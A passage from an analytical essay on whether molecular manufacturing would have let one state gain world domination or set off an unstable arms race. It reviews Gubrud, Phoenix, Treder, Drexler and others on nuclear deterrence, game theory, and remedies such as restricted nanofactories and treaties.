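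American restraint was partly a lack of means, because the atomic monopoly was much less powerful than it sounds. That restraint is therefore weaker support for Gubrud's view of democratic politicians than it first appears. By the official count, the United States had 2 atomic weapons at the end of 1945, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the country surrender. The United States would then have needed a huge army to occupy the Soviet Union, and it had recently sent most of its soldiers home.

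A leader in molecular manufacturing might have neither problem. It could build weapons much faster than the United States built bombs, and if the equipment worked without people, it could occupy and inspect a defeated country without conscripting millions of soldiers. In these respects, a four-year lead might allow more than it did in the 1940s.

In another respect, the comparison with the American atomic monopoly overstates the leader's advantage. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to fire back, but a state that built the first nanofactory would face several nuclear powers. The leader might also misjudge how much time it had. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the first Soviet test came the following month. Spies had helped by passing on the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb copied.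 A nanofactory's designs would be computer files, which are easier to steal than the plans and expertise for an atomic bomb plant.

Gubrud found the years after the monopoly less reassuring. According to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, American forces stayed ready throughout the 1950s to launch a massive pre-emptive nuclear strike if a major war seemed inevitable, even after the Soviet Union clearly had a credible deterrent. The politicians never ordered the strike, but the crisis of 1962 came close to triggering it. The American record is also a single case, and Gubrud's claim about reluctance applies only to democracies, so it gives no reason to expect the same from a dictator with a four-year lead.

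Phoenix wrote in Nanotechnology Now that a government with a "substantial but decreasing lead" might strike while it was still ahead, or attack a less advanced country to keep it from getting the technology. He added that until the weapons existed, nobody would know whether a surprise attack could bring a quick or cheap victory.

### Ways round nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening an attacker with losses greater than its possible gains. Wang noted in Nanotechnology Now that this does not require the ability to destroy the attacker completely, and that China had relied on a much lower level of threat for 30 years. To escape deterrence, the leading force would have to protect what it valued, stop the missiles, or disable them before launch. Gubrud considered all three in *Nanotechnology and International Security*.

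People can survive a nuclear explosion deep underground, although nothing material can survive inside the fireball. Gubrud imagined machines digging deep tunnels, possibly helped by tiny devices that would save energy by first cutting neat cracks in the rock. Other devices would help absorb the shock wave, and sealed life-support systems would keep out contamination. The factories would be so productive that a state could shelter its whole population, spread the shelters out so that they offered no obvious target, and build transport that could empty the cities in perhaps a few hours. He thought construction might take "a matter of days".

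That seems too fast for the early factories a leading state would have, and months would be more believable than days. Tunnelling ten cubic metres for each of 300 million people would mean removing about eight billion tonnes of rock. Lifting it 100 metres would take only about a fifth of the electricity that the United States generates in a day. But if the job needed a million tonnes of digging machinery, making that machinery in Phoenix's primitive nanofactories would use about twelve days of the country's entire electricity output.

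Other governments would also see building shelters as preparation for war. Gubrud acknowledged this and suggested that a state might wait for a crisis before starting. He also pointed out that a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, could build shelters while arousing much less suspicion, and that nuclear powers might then be unable to resist doing the same. If they all did, no country would gain much advantage.

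Missile defence has traditionally had to be almost perfect, because one warhead that gets through can do unacceptable damage. An attacker can also set a warhead to explode when an interceptor reaches it, which opens a gap in the defences for the next warhead. Gubrud thought molecular manufacturing would make interceptors small, very capable and available in almost any number. Even so, he claimed only that they could significantly thin out a limited attack.

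Gubrud's most alarming suggestion was that machines as small as tiny insects could covertly enter another country, find its nuclear weapons and either swarm onto them at an agreed moment or quietly disable some critical part. Governments have usually tolerated peacetime spying and have not treated it as grounds for nuclear war, so the victim might have no obvious point at which to retaliate. He wrote that discovering such an infiltration could be the last warning a backward state received before it was "irreversibly disarmed".

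These methods would be more effective together. The illustrative table below assumes that interceptors stop 99% of the warheads a state launches. It shows how many would get through on average, with and without a covert attack that first disables 99% of the arsenal.

| Warheads in the arsenal | Get through interceptors alone | Get through after a covert attack as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15 | 0.15 |
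| 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

An arsenal of 1,500 warheads is roughly what the United States and Russia each deployed under their last arms treaty. Even after both kinds of attack, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one warhead got through. A ruthless government might accept that risk if it also had good shelters. But the calculation treats each failure as independent, and one undiscovered fault could make thousands of identical interceptors miss. The leading state could not test the whole system against a real enemy beforehand. It would also have to disarm every hostile nuclear power at nearly the same time, since an attack on one would warn the others.

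Phoenix was more confident about the leader's chances. He thought a war against a conventionally armed power would probably be "rapid and decisive", as would a war against a nuclear power if politics or missile defences kept it from using its weapons. Even after a nuclear attack, he expected the leader to survive and keep fighting, because self-contained nanofactories could be scattered widely and could quickly rebuild what the bombs destroyed.

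This shows that the leader might win a nuclear war, but not that it would start one. A government could keep most of its factories and still lose its largest cities and millions of people. Phoenix's argument against deterrence holds only if the government cared little about those losses or had already moved its population into shelters like Gubrud's.

### How a nuclear power could respond

Gubrud called his own schemes for disarming a nuclear power "Strangelovian", after the nuclear war film Dr. Strangelove, because they assumed that one side raced ahead while the other did nothing. A nuclear power that saw the danger could build more weapons, hide them better and develop new ways of getting them past defences. By his count, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945. He thought that, with conventional technology, larger nuclear powers, including China and India, could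 reach tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade, and a country with American resources could build hundreds of thousands.

In the table above, a larger arsenal makes a big difference. With 50,000 warheads, a state could lose 99% to sabotage and 99% of the rest to interceptors and still expect to land five. But a decade is longer than the few years that Gubrud allowed the leader. A rival that waited for proof of a working nanofactory would be too late to respond this way, unless it could build a nanofactory too. It could disperse its existing weapons more quickly, or prepare to launch them at the first sign of interference, which would make the covert attack much riskier for the leader and accidental war more likely.

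Weapons might also become harder to hide. Nuclear states have relied on missile submarines because an enemy cannot easily find them all. Gubrud expected that once a build-up had filled the oceans with tiny sensors, it would be impossible to hide anything as large as an American Trident submarine. But he thought this would happen late in an arms race. A leading state with only its first generation of machines might be able to make billions of sensors and still lack a reliable way to power them underwater, collect their data and distinguish submarines from whales.

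Radiation can break the bonds in a part only a few atoms wide, and Gubrud thought that nanoscale systems, especially early ones, were likely to be unusually sensitive to it. Engineers could make later versions tougher, but these would perform substantially worse, and he doubted that even they could withstand the most drastic radiological weapons. A nuclear state could build devices to blanket whole regions with radioactive material, which would disable an invading force of small machines and kill most living things there. This would be a terrible defence, but it might still deter an invader that wanted to take the territory.

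If the nuclear power also acquired molecular manufacturing, Gubrud could easily imagine it building millions of warheads. He therefore thought the technology might produce rampant nuclear proliferation and a new balance of terror that might not be stable. Much later, Umbrello and Baum listed nuclear disarmament among the probable benefits of atomically precise manufacturing. The two predictions differ partly because a state has less need of nuclear weapons if it can defend itself in other ways, but strong reason to keep them if it feels it is falling behind.

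Wang suggested that a country could deter attack without relying on warheads by stationing crews in nanofactory-built spacecraft near asteroids and comets for months or years, ready to steer these objects towards an enemy on Earth. He thought this might be stabilising, because even a much stronger power would hesitate to wipe out a country that could retaliate this way. But a country would probably need nanofactories to build such a fleet, so the deterrent would do little for one that had fallen badly behind.

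### What domination would have required

The leader could have dominated most countries without overcoming nuclear deterrence. Gubrud expected countries that could not develop the technology to depend on those that had it, and he thought they might have to make political concessions to get access. A government with overwhelming conventional forces and cheap goods to offer might not need to fight them. But this would not have been complete world domination, as Bostrom defines it, because the nuclear powers could still have refused its demands.

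The leader could have overcome them only by finishing its shelters, interceptors and disarming machines before a rival built a nanofactory or greatly enlarged its arsenal. Gubrud thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanoscale systems reached "a very refined state of development". If that took ten years and the lead lasted three, the leader could never have attacked safely. If designs prepared in advance worked almost at once, as Drexler and Phoenix hoped, it might have been able to within months. Nobody could know which estimate was right before the machines existed, but Yudkowsky's point about debugging favours the longer one. Secrecy would have helped the leader, but large-scale shelters would have been hard to hide.

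Domination would also have required a government willing to attack countries that had not attacked it, relying on a system never tried in war. The American experience suggests that a democracy might not take the opportunity, but it is weak evidence of how a government would act if it expected to win without losing its own cities.

Even after one state had won, other groups could have started new programmes. Treder wrote in his essay for IEET that nanotechnology arms programmes would be harder to track than nuclear ones, because nuclear programmes need massive research and industrial development. The victor would therefore have had to watch laboratories and workshops all over the world indefinitely. Phoenix thought one power might manage this with enough sensors and weapons, but only by crippling science and industry and oppressing civilians on a large scale. He expected the arrangement to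 be stable, with only internal threats to the government in charge, and that government to become disastrously corrupt.

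## Why was an arms race between equals expected to be unstable?

The prospect of several equally advanced states worried Gubrud. None could disarm the others at leisure, but each would fear that a rival might soon be able to. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he called this fear "ultimately the most compelling reason" to expect an arms race. He thought even countries with no quarrel were at some risk as long as they kept separate armed forces within reach of each other.

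### Two kinds of stability

Gubrud took his terms from Cold War nuclear strategy. An arms race is stable if surging ahead brings no significant advantage, because the rival will match any extra effort and a slight miscalculation does little harm. A crisis is stable if moving first brings no significant advantage, whether the move is to mobilise, seize territory or attack. The PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still uses these two ideas as its baseline definition of strategic stability, though only for nuclear forces.

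The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory of crisis stability in 1960. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, explains that if one side's nuclear weapons can destroy the other's, firing first may bring a real advantage. Each government knows that the other may be thinking the same way, and this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could push them into a war that neither wanted. Schelling thought this fear could push two countries into war when their relations were already very bad for some other reason, but he never claimed that it was the main cause of war.

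Acton regards arms race instability and crisis instability as the same phenomenon "on very different timescales". A state that fears a nuclear attack can fire its own weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons over several months, or build new ones over several years. Because building new weapons takes years, other governments usually have time to notice and negotiate. If nanofactories cut that time to days, a government could start and finish a major build-up during a single crisis.

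### Losing ground on an exponential curve

Gubrud thought even a few-to-one advantage in forces might guarantee the success of a pre-emptive strike. A state that fell two doublings behind would face a four-to-one disadvantage. Two doublings would take half an hour with Gubrud's fastest replicators and one day with Phoenix's primitive nanofactory.

A late start mattered much less in the Cold War than it was expected to in a molecular manufacturing arms race. If two countries can each make 1,000 warheads a year and one starts a month late, it will stay about 80 warheads behind for as long as both keep building. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States but had the larger peak arsenal, an estimated 40,000 weapons in 1986 compared with an American peak of 31,000 in 1967, according to *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research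 institute.

A government would also need time to detect a build-up, confirm it and decide what to do. If that took a week, a rival whose factories doubled in number every 12 hours would by then have more than 16,000 times its original number. A cautious government would therefore want to start building before it had proof. Its rival would see this and have the same reason to start.

Gubrud doubted that states could hold back for long when they could produce vastly more weapons at little cost. Yet he also wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union could probably have made several times as many nuclear weapons without ruining their economies, but had no reason to. A few hundred warheads can destroy a country, so it matters little whether its enemy has 1,000 or 30,000. His argument therefore holds only if nanofactory weapons are more like tanks and aircraft, where the side with more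 tends to win.

An arms race could be unstable even if the competitors were not exactly equal. Gubrud thought a state that knew it had slower replicators or fewer resources might start early and in secret, then feel compelled to attack once its enemies found out. An established superpower might see a newcomer building quickly and attack before the newcomer caught up.

Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy officer, expected a slower race. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006), he estimated that a build-up would take weeks or months, and thought that several such races might break out regularly around the world. Even weeks would give governments time to talk to each other, but the first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic arms took two and a half years to produce an agreement.

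### Forces mingled at sea and in orbit

Once the competitors approached the limits of their energy and materials, neither could pull ahead quickly just by copying factories. Gubrud thought the confrontation would still be unstable, because by then their machines would be mixed together in places that nobody owned. In the oceans, for example, opposing forces would be in contact throughout the water.

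The more machines there are in a given space, the closer together they are. A billion devices spread evenly through the world's oceans would be about 1.1 kilometres apart, and a trillion would be about 110 metres apart. A weapon would then have a tenth as far to travel, which would leave its target a tenth of the time to react.

Shortly before an attack, the attacker could send all its devices an encrypted order to strike at the same moment. The victim could not coordinate its response in advance. Even if its machines automatically fired back when they detected an ambush, the alarm could travel no faster than light, and most of them would already be under attack when it arrived. Gubrud thought the argument was even stronger for fleets in Earth orbit, where some weapons might strike at or near the speed of light.

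He expected land borders to be somewhat different. Missiles stationed there could do terrible damage in the first few minutes of a war, but adding more would not keep shortening their flight time, because the cities and bases behind the border would not move.

Fast automatic retaliation might make an ambush less attractive but would also make accidental war more likely. Phoenix argued in Nanotechnology Now that intermingled forces of complex weapons could not stay stable for long, because one side would eventually mistake something for an attack and respond with a real one. He thought the outcome might depend on how each side had programmed its weapons. Governments might tolerate small or accidental attacks if they lost only machines.

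Gubrud's argument shows that striking first could win the opening battle, but that might not be enough to win the war. Suppose each side has deployed ten days' production of machines in the oceans, and a surprise attack destroys all of one side's machines while the attacker loses a tenth of its own. If both countries' factories survive and keep working at the same rate, the attacker's advantage will fall to about two to one after another ten days (nineteen days' production against ten). Phoenix had argued that scattered nanofactories could survive even a nuclear attack, which would help the victim of a surprise attack as much as it helped a would-be conqueror. The attacker would have to use its brief superiority to reach the factories.

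Whether an arms race between equals would be unstable depends on the balance between attack and defence. In their chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Treder and Phoenix called this balance one of the biggest unanswered questions. They thought that if defence proved relatively easy, several powers could coexist even if some were unreliable. Gubrud mostly assumed that the attacker would have the advantage, at least where the opposing forces were intermingled.

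Gubrud accepted that large nuclear arsenals ought to deter anything likely to lead to their use, but he worried that a commander might expect to confine the fighting to the oceans and orbit, away from cities. Nuclear deterrence could make that gamble more tempting, since both sides would have good reason not to escalate.

### The precedent of 1949 to 1962

Gubrud's main historical precedent was the period between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He thought the most dangerous change was the arrival of intercontinental missiles at the end of the 1950s. Military planners then had to assume that a war would begin with missiles hitting their main air and missile bases, with only minutes of warning and possibly no time to launch any aircraft or missiles. He wrote that this was why the United States was prepared to confront the Soviet Union over missiles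 in Cuba, and why it had to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey in return.

Some of Acton's evidence supports this reading. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been content with a small long-range force until early 1962. He then learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Fear of a surprise attack seems to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba, which nearly caused a war.

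Gubrud also wrote that President Kennedy's top military advisers recommended attacking Cuba at once, and that the Soviet commander there had standing orders to use tactical nuclear weapons if attacked. The claim about standing orders now looks too strong, because Soviet documents suggest that Moscow had told the commander not to use the weapons without permission. Nobody knows whether he would have obeyed during an invasion.

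One objection to the precedent of the nuclear arms race is that it did not end in nuclear war. Caughley concludes that nuclear arms races "have not led inexorably to nuclear war". But he also cites an observation, made about India and Pakistan, that the early stages of a nuclear build-up are the most dangerous. After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet and American leaders improved their direct communications, and the race first slowed ten years later with the strategic arms talks. Gubrud similarly thought that mutual assured destruction, the prospect that a nuclear war would destroy both sides, gradually became common sense.

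The superpowers survived the early stage of the nuclear arms race and then had decades to learn from it. In a build-up that lasted a few weeks, leaders might have no time to learn from the first bad scare before the second. But they would start with hotlines and a good deal of knowledge about how the nuclear race nearly went wrong, which Kennedy and Khrushchev did not have.

### How the weapons differ

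Treder and Phoenix thought it was a mistake to expect another long stand-off just because the nuclear one had lasted. The table combines the contrasts Phoenix drew in Nanotechnology Now with those in Treder's IEET essay, "War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology".

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Weapons made in nanofactories |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of building | Difficult, slow and expensive | Easy and cheap |
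| Testing | Easy for others to monitor | Often easy to hide |
| Obsolescence | Slow | Very rapid |
| Peaceful uses | Almost none | Almost every design has some |
| Possible owners | A few states | Many states, and perhaps small groups |
| Warning of a build-up | Usually years | Perhaps one night |
| Damage | Indiscriminate and lasting | Easier to control and switch off |

Several of these differences would make the weapons hard to track. In the article reprinted by The Kurzweil Library, Phoenix pointed out that nuclear technology is good for only a few things, such as bombs, electricity and cancer treatment, so a fairly small international effort had controlled various aspects of it. A nanofactory, by contrast, would be useful to almost everyone. In the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, he and Treder wrote that someone could smuggle a "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum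 and use it to build larger ones.

Rapid obsolescence would make it harder to rely on retaliation. The United States still depends on Minuteman III missiles, which it first deployed in 1970, because a nuclear warhead does not need to be modern to destroy a city. If a new defence could make last month's weapons useless, a government could never be sure that its deterrent still worked. It would also have a reason to use its weapons before they became obsolete.

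More owners of nanofactories would make a balance harder to find. Caughley describes a version of this problem among today's nuclear powers. The United States may want as many weapons as China and Russia combined, while each of them may want about as many as the United States. All three can be satisfied only if none of them has any weapons. Treder and Phoenix thought the Cold War had been comparatively stable partly because it had only two main players, and they expected a nanofactory arms race to have far more.

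The loss of warning time before an attack is easy to exaggerate, because a nuclear missile can already cross the world in about half an hour. Nanofactories would mainly shorten the warning of a build-up, which has usually been years.

The last row of the table suggests that a war might kill fewer people, because the weapons would be more controllable. But Phoenix thought this control would also make war more likely. He wrote that nuclear weapons are easier to stockpile than to use, and that the opposite would be true of weapons from nanofactories.

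Treder conceded in his essay that uncertainty about an enemy's capabilities could make governments cautious. A government that cannot find all its rival's factories cannot be confident of destroying them. But he thought the same uncertainty might tempt a government to strike early, before the technology spread. Caution seems more likely if both sides already have hidden factories, and an early strike if one side thinks its rival has only just begun.

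### Losing the restraint of trade

Treder's essay gave a second reason to expect instability. He thought mutual assured destruction and countries' dependence on each other for trade had prevented a third world war. Nanofactories would let a country make almost everything it needed from local materials, so it would have less reason to stay on good terms with its trading partners.

Treder and Phoenix took this further in their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. A country may now profit more from trading with an intact neighbour than from owning a ruined one, but with cheap manufacturing a conqueror could rebuild quickly and would not have to risk its own soldiers. Countries would still trade designs and other information, but Treder and Phoenix doubted this would keep the peace, because information is easy to copy and countries might accuse each other of stealing it.

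The argument is weakest in its assumption that trade prevents major wars. In *Globalization and American Power*, Waltz recalls that people before the First World War also expected close economic ties to bring peace. Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* that countries would no longer fight because war would be unprofitable. The war showed that such ties can fail to prevent a major conflict, though they may still make one less likely.

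Self-sufficiency could also remove reasons to fight. Treder himself imagined a United States that no longer needed to import oil, and Phoenix thought that material abundance might reduce the desire for war if countries distributed it wisely. Gubrud was less hopeful. He had argued in 1997 that trade would decline, and he expected countries to compete instead for the oceans, Antarctica and outer space, which the new machines would make worth owning. He thought this was the issue most likely to turn even friendly democracies against each other.

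The effect of lost trade would probably come too late to matter in the first weeks after a breakthrough, because countries would need time to replace their imports, and their habits and alliances would last for a while. The argument about trade applies better to whether peace could last for decades among states that all had nanofactories.

### The temptation to strike while ahead

A leader loses more by waiting when its rivals are catching up quickly, so Phoenix thought a shrinking lead might tempt a government to strike. In the earlier illustration of two states with 12-hour doubling times, the leader's advantage in capacity falls from 1,024:1 to 4:1 in the four days after its capacity reaches the ceiling. The leader's government would have very little time to find out whether the rival was hostile.

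Treder and Phoenix added that expecting a first strike could itself lead to one. If every state believes that the first to get nanofactories will immediately attack the others, then a state that gets them and has not been attacked can conclude that it must be first. It also knows that its lead will not last, which gives it a reason to attack at once.

How much a state could infer from not being attacked depends on how ruthless its rivals are. Suppose it thinks at first there is a 50% chance that a rival already has nanofactories. If such a rival would have attacked by now with 90% probability, the absence of an attack lowers that chance to about 9%. If the probability of an attack was only 20%, the chance is still about 44%. The state can be confident of being first only if it already believes its rivals are extremely aggressive.

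### A two-state game

A simple game helps separate fear from ambition. Two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build up or hold back. The illustrative numbers below show how much one state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, but a state that holds back while its rival builds gets the worst result, so each state's decision depends on how much it trusts the other. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival builds. Building is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival also builds. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 3p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is therefore better only when p is more than 50%.

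Two peaceful states can end up in an arms race because neither is sure the other is holding back. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game or stag hunt. Verification can prevent the race by giving each state good evidence that the other is holding back.

Now suppose that building alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because it would let a state dominate its rival. Building is then better whether the rival refrains (4 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A state would build even if it were certain that its rival would not, so reassurance alone would not stop it.

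Verification could still help if inspectors caught a build-up early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose they have a 50% chance of doing so, and that when they succeed, both states end up with 1, as if both had built from the start. Building alone is then worth only 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Holding back becomes the better choice again if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. But with a doubling time of 12 hours, inspectors who visited once a month would almost always be too late.

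Gubrud mostly had the assurance game in mind. He expected states to build because they feared falling behind, and he thought openness could reassure them if they adopted it before a confrontation began. But he also mentioned the chance to get ahead on an exponential curve, and a state that could use its lead to strike "with impunity" would be in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

In their 2008 chapter, Treder and Phoenix leaned towards the prisoner's dilemma. They described a "winner-take-all situation" in which the first state to gain an advantage would have every incentive to take molecular manufacturing away from everyone else. Treder's argument about trade could also turn the original game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose half of the 3 points for mutual restraint come from trade that would stop if either side armed. If nanofactories made that trade worthless, mutual restraint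 would be worth only 1.5 points, less than the 2 for building alone, and each side would do better by building whatever the other did.

Umbrello and Baum doubted that most states would want to race. They pointed out that only ten of the world's roughly 200 countries had ever built nuclear weapons, that only two of those had waged an open-ended arms race, and that nothing comparable had happened with biological or chemical weapons. This is useful evidence that arms races are not inevitable. But many countries stayed out of the nuclear race because of the expense or because they had a nuclear-armed ally, and cheap nanofactories would remove the first reason. The biological example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, which had no inspections.

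Umbrello and Baum also expected states to use molecular manufacturing mainly for precise weapons, which could deter attacks without the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. But according to Acton, some governments already fear that an enemy could use precise conventional weapons to destroy their nuclear forces before launch, then use missile defences to stop any missiles that survived. Cheaper precision weapons might therefore help countries disarm in calm times but make them more likely to fire first in a crisis.

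Treder and Phoenix wrote that their case for instability needed careful scrutiny because, if it was wrong but plausible, it might lead to "unnecessary and destructive attempts at pre-emption". In the assurance game, if their chapter convinces a government that its rival will probably build, that government gains a reason to build first.

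## What remedies were proposed, and would they have concentrated power too?

Most of these writers also proposed ways to avoid the dangers they described. Any such plan has to settle who holds the unrestricted machines (those that can build anything, including weapons and more factories), who checks that holder, and what happens if one state stays out. Giving one government all the unrestricted machines could prevent an arms race, but that government would then have the power over everyone else that Drexler and CRN had warned about.

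### Drexler's sealed laboratories and active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wanted the leading force to be trustworthy and hoped democracies would be that force. They could use their temporary lead to spread the benefits of assemblers without handing out assemblers that could build anything.

One proposed remedy was to limit the machines themselves. A replicator could have a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or it could need a synthetic "vitamin" that did not exist outside the laboratory. Other assemblers could be built to make only certain products. The Foresight Institute later put a similar idea into voluntary guidelines. In Vandermolen's summary, they advise engineers to avoid replicators entirely, or at least to design them so that they cannot work in a natural environment.

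Drexler proposed giving researchers a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb. A user would plug it into a computer and direct the assemblers inside. The seal would let out information but no physical material, and breaking it would destroy the contents. Thousands of inventors could then work on new products without being able to take out an assembler. But whoever made the laboratories would still have unrestricted assemblers, and somebody would have to decide which inventions to build outside them.

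These limits might stop accidents and amateurs, but not a government that had developed its own assemblers. To defend against such a government, Drexler proposed "active shields", automated defences that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Engineers would develop the shields in the laboratory by inventing attacks and improving the defences until they reliably won.

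Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected to this idea in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, quotes him as saying that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". "Nothing" seems too strong, since most people's immune systems never seriously harm them. But a small error rate is harder to accept in a system that protects our only biosphere than in one body among billions. Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

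Control of the shield is a more serious problem. A system that could find and destroy any dangerous machine on Earth could also disarm a rival's army, and whoever wrote its definition of "dangerous" would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Other governments would have good reason to treat its arrival on their territory as an invasion.

Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that how people handle technologies such as nanotechnology and machine intelligence may determine whether they have a future. One approach would be to develop defences before offensive capabilities spread. Buterin proposes a similar approach, d/acc, but wants the defence decentralised. The molecular factories that built the defences could also build weapons, so putting defence first would require a period when only a few trusted groups had the factories, and they would have to finish the defences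 before anyone else caught up.

### CRN's restricted nanofactories

In a 2003 article reprinted by The Kurzweil Library, Phoenix suggested that the safest course might be a single international development programme. The programme would distribute the technology widely but build tight limits into it. Phoenix thought that separate national programmes would multiply the risks, partly because any of them could bypass the restrictions.

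Vandermolen adopted CRN's plan, in which a closely guarded crash programme would build a nanofactory before any competitor could. The programme would then give nanofactories to governments and organisations around the world, and perhaps eventually to individuals, with priority for the poorest regions. These would be the only approved molecular manufacturing machines, and internal controls would limit what they could make. A nanofactory would destroy itself if anyone tried to get at its protected parts. Many would break this way, but they would be cheap to replace.

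The plan relies on giving people free nanofactories so that they have less reason to develop their own and the programme faces fewer rivals. This might satisfy a country that wanted water filters, houses and computers, but it offers much less to one that wants a better army than its neighbour's. Phoenix expected armed forces to pursue the technology whatever the public thought. He also expected the cost of an independent programme to fall from billions of dollars to perhaps $100 million within a decade. The offer would then have to satisfy many more states, as well as companies.

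It would also have to withstand hackers. A single successful hack could defeat it, because someone who removed the limits from one nanofactory could use that nanofactory to make others without limits.

The programme's managers would have enormous power even if nobody cheated. Vandermolen suggested using the supply of nanofactories as leverage to stop governments from starting their own programmes, or even to make them meet their citizens' needs. He also considered making the machines depend on a controlled additive in their raw material, but saw that this would make the raw material at least as valuable as oil and defeat the purpose of making the technology freely available.

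CRN's plan partly conflicts with its aim of preventing a monopoly, because the international programme would be the only approved supplier, even though it would not belong to a single nation, bloc or company. The plan would do more for another aim that Treder listed, sharing the benefits widely enough to avoid a "nano-divide".

Vandermolen wanted the United States to lead in creating the international organisation but not to govern it alone. Europe, Japan, South Korea, China and India were all doing relevant research, so a purely American programme might lose the race, and an American monopoly would damage the country's image. He did not argue that such a monopoly would be dangerous in itself. He admitted that keeping an international programme secure would be "horrendously difficult", but he thought the alternatives were worse. He compared leaving matters to the market to giving every country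 a nuclear reactor and assuming that nobody would build a bomb, and he thought a research ban would leave law-abiding countries with no defence against one that cheated.

An international administration might also take too long to create. In an October 2003 announcement from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Treder said that it might take as long as twenty years and that the technology could arrive sooner. Phoenix added that a country with an established programme would be less likely to join.

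### Inspection and treaties

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud proposed a treaty between states rather than a single owner of the technology. He acknowledged that people could easily dismiss a ban on using assemblers to make weapons as unverifiable, but argued that the mass build-up he feared would be easier to see. States could promise not to produce weapons in such quantities or prepare the facilities to do so, and they could let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory.

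Inspection would work best while a state still had to build its factories. Once a country had thousands of nanofactories making cars and furniture, it could send them weapon designs and have an arsenal soon afterwards. Inspectors would then have to watch what every factory made, because they would learn little from counting factories.

Gubrud wanted governments to act in peacetime, because a serious crisis would probably drive states out of a weak agreement. But he thought public fear of war was the only natural source of support for arms control, and people fear war least when they are at peace. Apart from continuing nuclear disarmament, his most urgent proposal was a treaty against placing or testing weapons in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted governments to settle in advance who owned the resources of space and the oceans.

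He saw no way to avoid another world war in the long run except an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". He recognised that a world government might become a "global tyranny" and hoped that countries could agree on common laws while keeping their own local ones. He did not explain who would command the system's forces or how anyone could remove a commander who abused them.

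Sean Howard, editor of *Disarmament Diplomacy*, drafted two versions of a treaty on "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. The milder version adapts the 1967 Outer Space Treaty almost article by article. It would allow peaceful nanotechnology but forbid states to develop, test or deploy any nanotechnological weapon. Governments would have to authorise and supervise private work, report their activities to the United Nations and open their facilities to each other's inspectors.

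Howard noted that nanotechnology would involve far more facilities, of far more kinds, than space exploration. Yet his inspection article keeps the old treaty's requirement of "reasonable advance notice". That requirement made sense for Moon bases, which nobody could hide in a week, but it would give someone time to drive away with Phoenix's 9-kilogram nanofactory.

Howard's stricter version would ban all engineering of atoms and molecules, treating the nanoscale as a wilderness. He accepted that the same reasoning would lead to the abolition of nuclear energy and nuclear research. Both versions cover far more than molecular manufacturing, including a great deal of ordinary nanotechnology, which would make a ban very hard to negotiate.

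He also argued that governments cannot write precise rules for a technology before they know what it can do, but that if they wait, they may end up "securely locking the empty stable".

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, thought the idea of an inner space treaty was "not very convincing". In Altmann (2005), *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, he took molecular nanotechnology seriously as a possibility but set it aside and concentrated on weapons that might arrive sooner. Preventive arms control means agreeing limits on a weapon before anyone deploys it, preferably while it is still in development. Among other things, he recommended:

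- a ban on nearly all mobile robots smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, civilian ones included
- a ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres
- a ban on armed vehicles and aircraft without crews or, failing that, a rule that a person must decide when to fire
- a ban on all space weapons

These rules apply to products, so they would still make sense if a nanofactory made them. The ban on small robots would cover Gubrud's insect-sized saboteurs, for example, and inspectors could look for them with portable microscopes. But a state could obey most of Altmann's rules for years and then make the banned weapons in days, so his limits would be much more useful against a slow build-up than a sudden one.

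The United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, so Altmann thought it could hold back for a considerable time without falling behind, which would give governments time to negotiate. If it would not, he suggested that other countries could sign treaties without it and hope to influence American politics, as they had with the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines. That is reasonable when the leader's advantage grows slowly, but it would be dangerous if the leader could outproduce all the signatories within weeks.

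### Monopoly or spread

The table applies the three tests to each plan. The authors left some of these answers implicit.

| Plan | Who holds unrestricted machines? | Who checks the holder? | What if one state stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | The leading force | Mainly its own institutions | The leading force stops it or relies on shields |
| CRN and Vandermolen | An international programme | Member governments | It loses access to approved nanofactories but may build its own |
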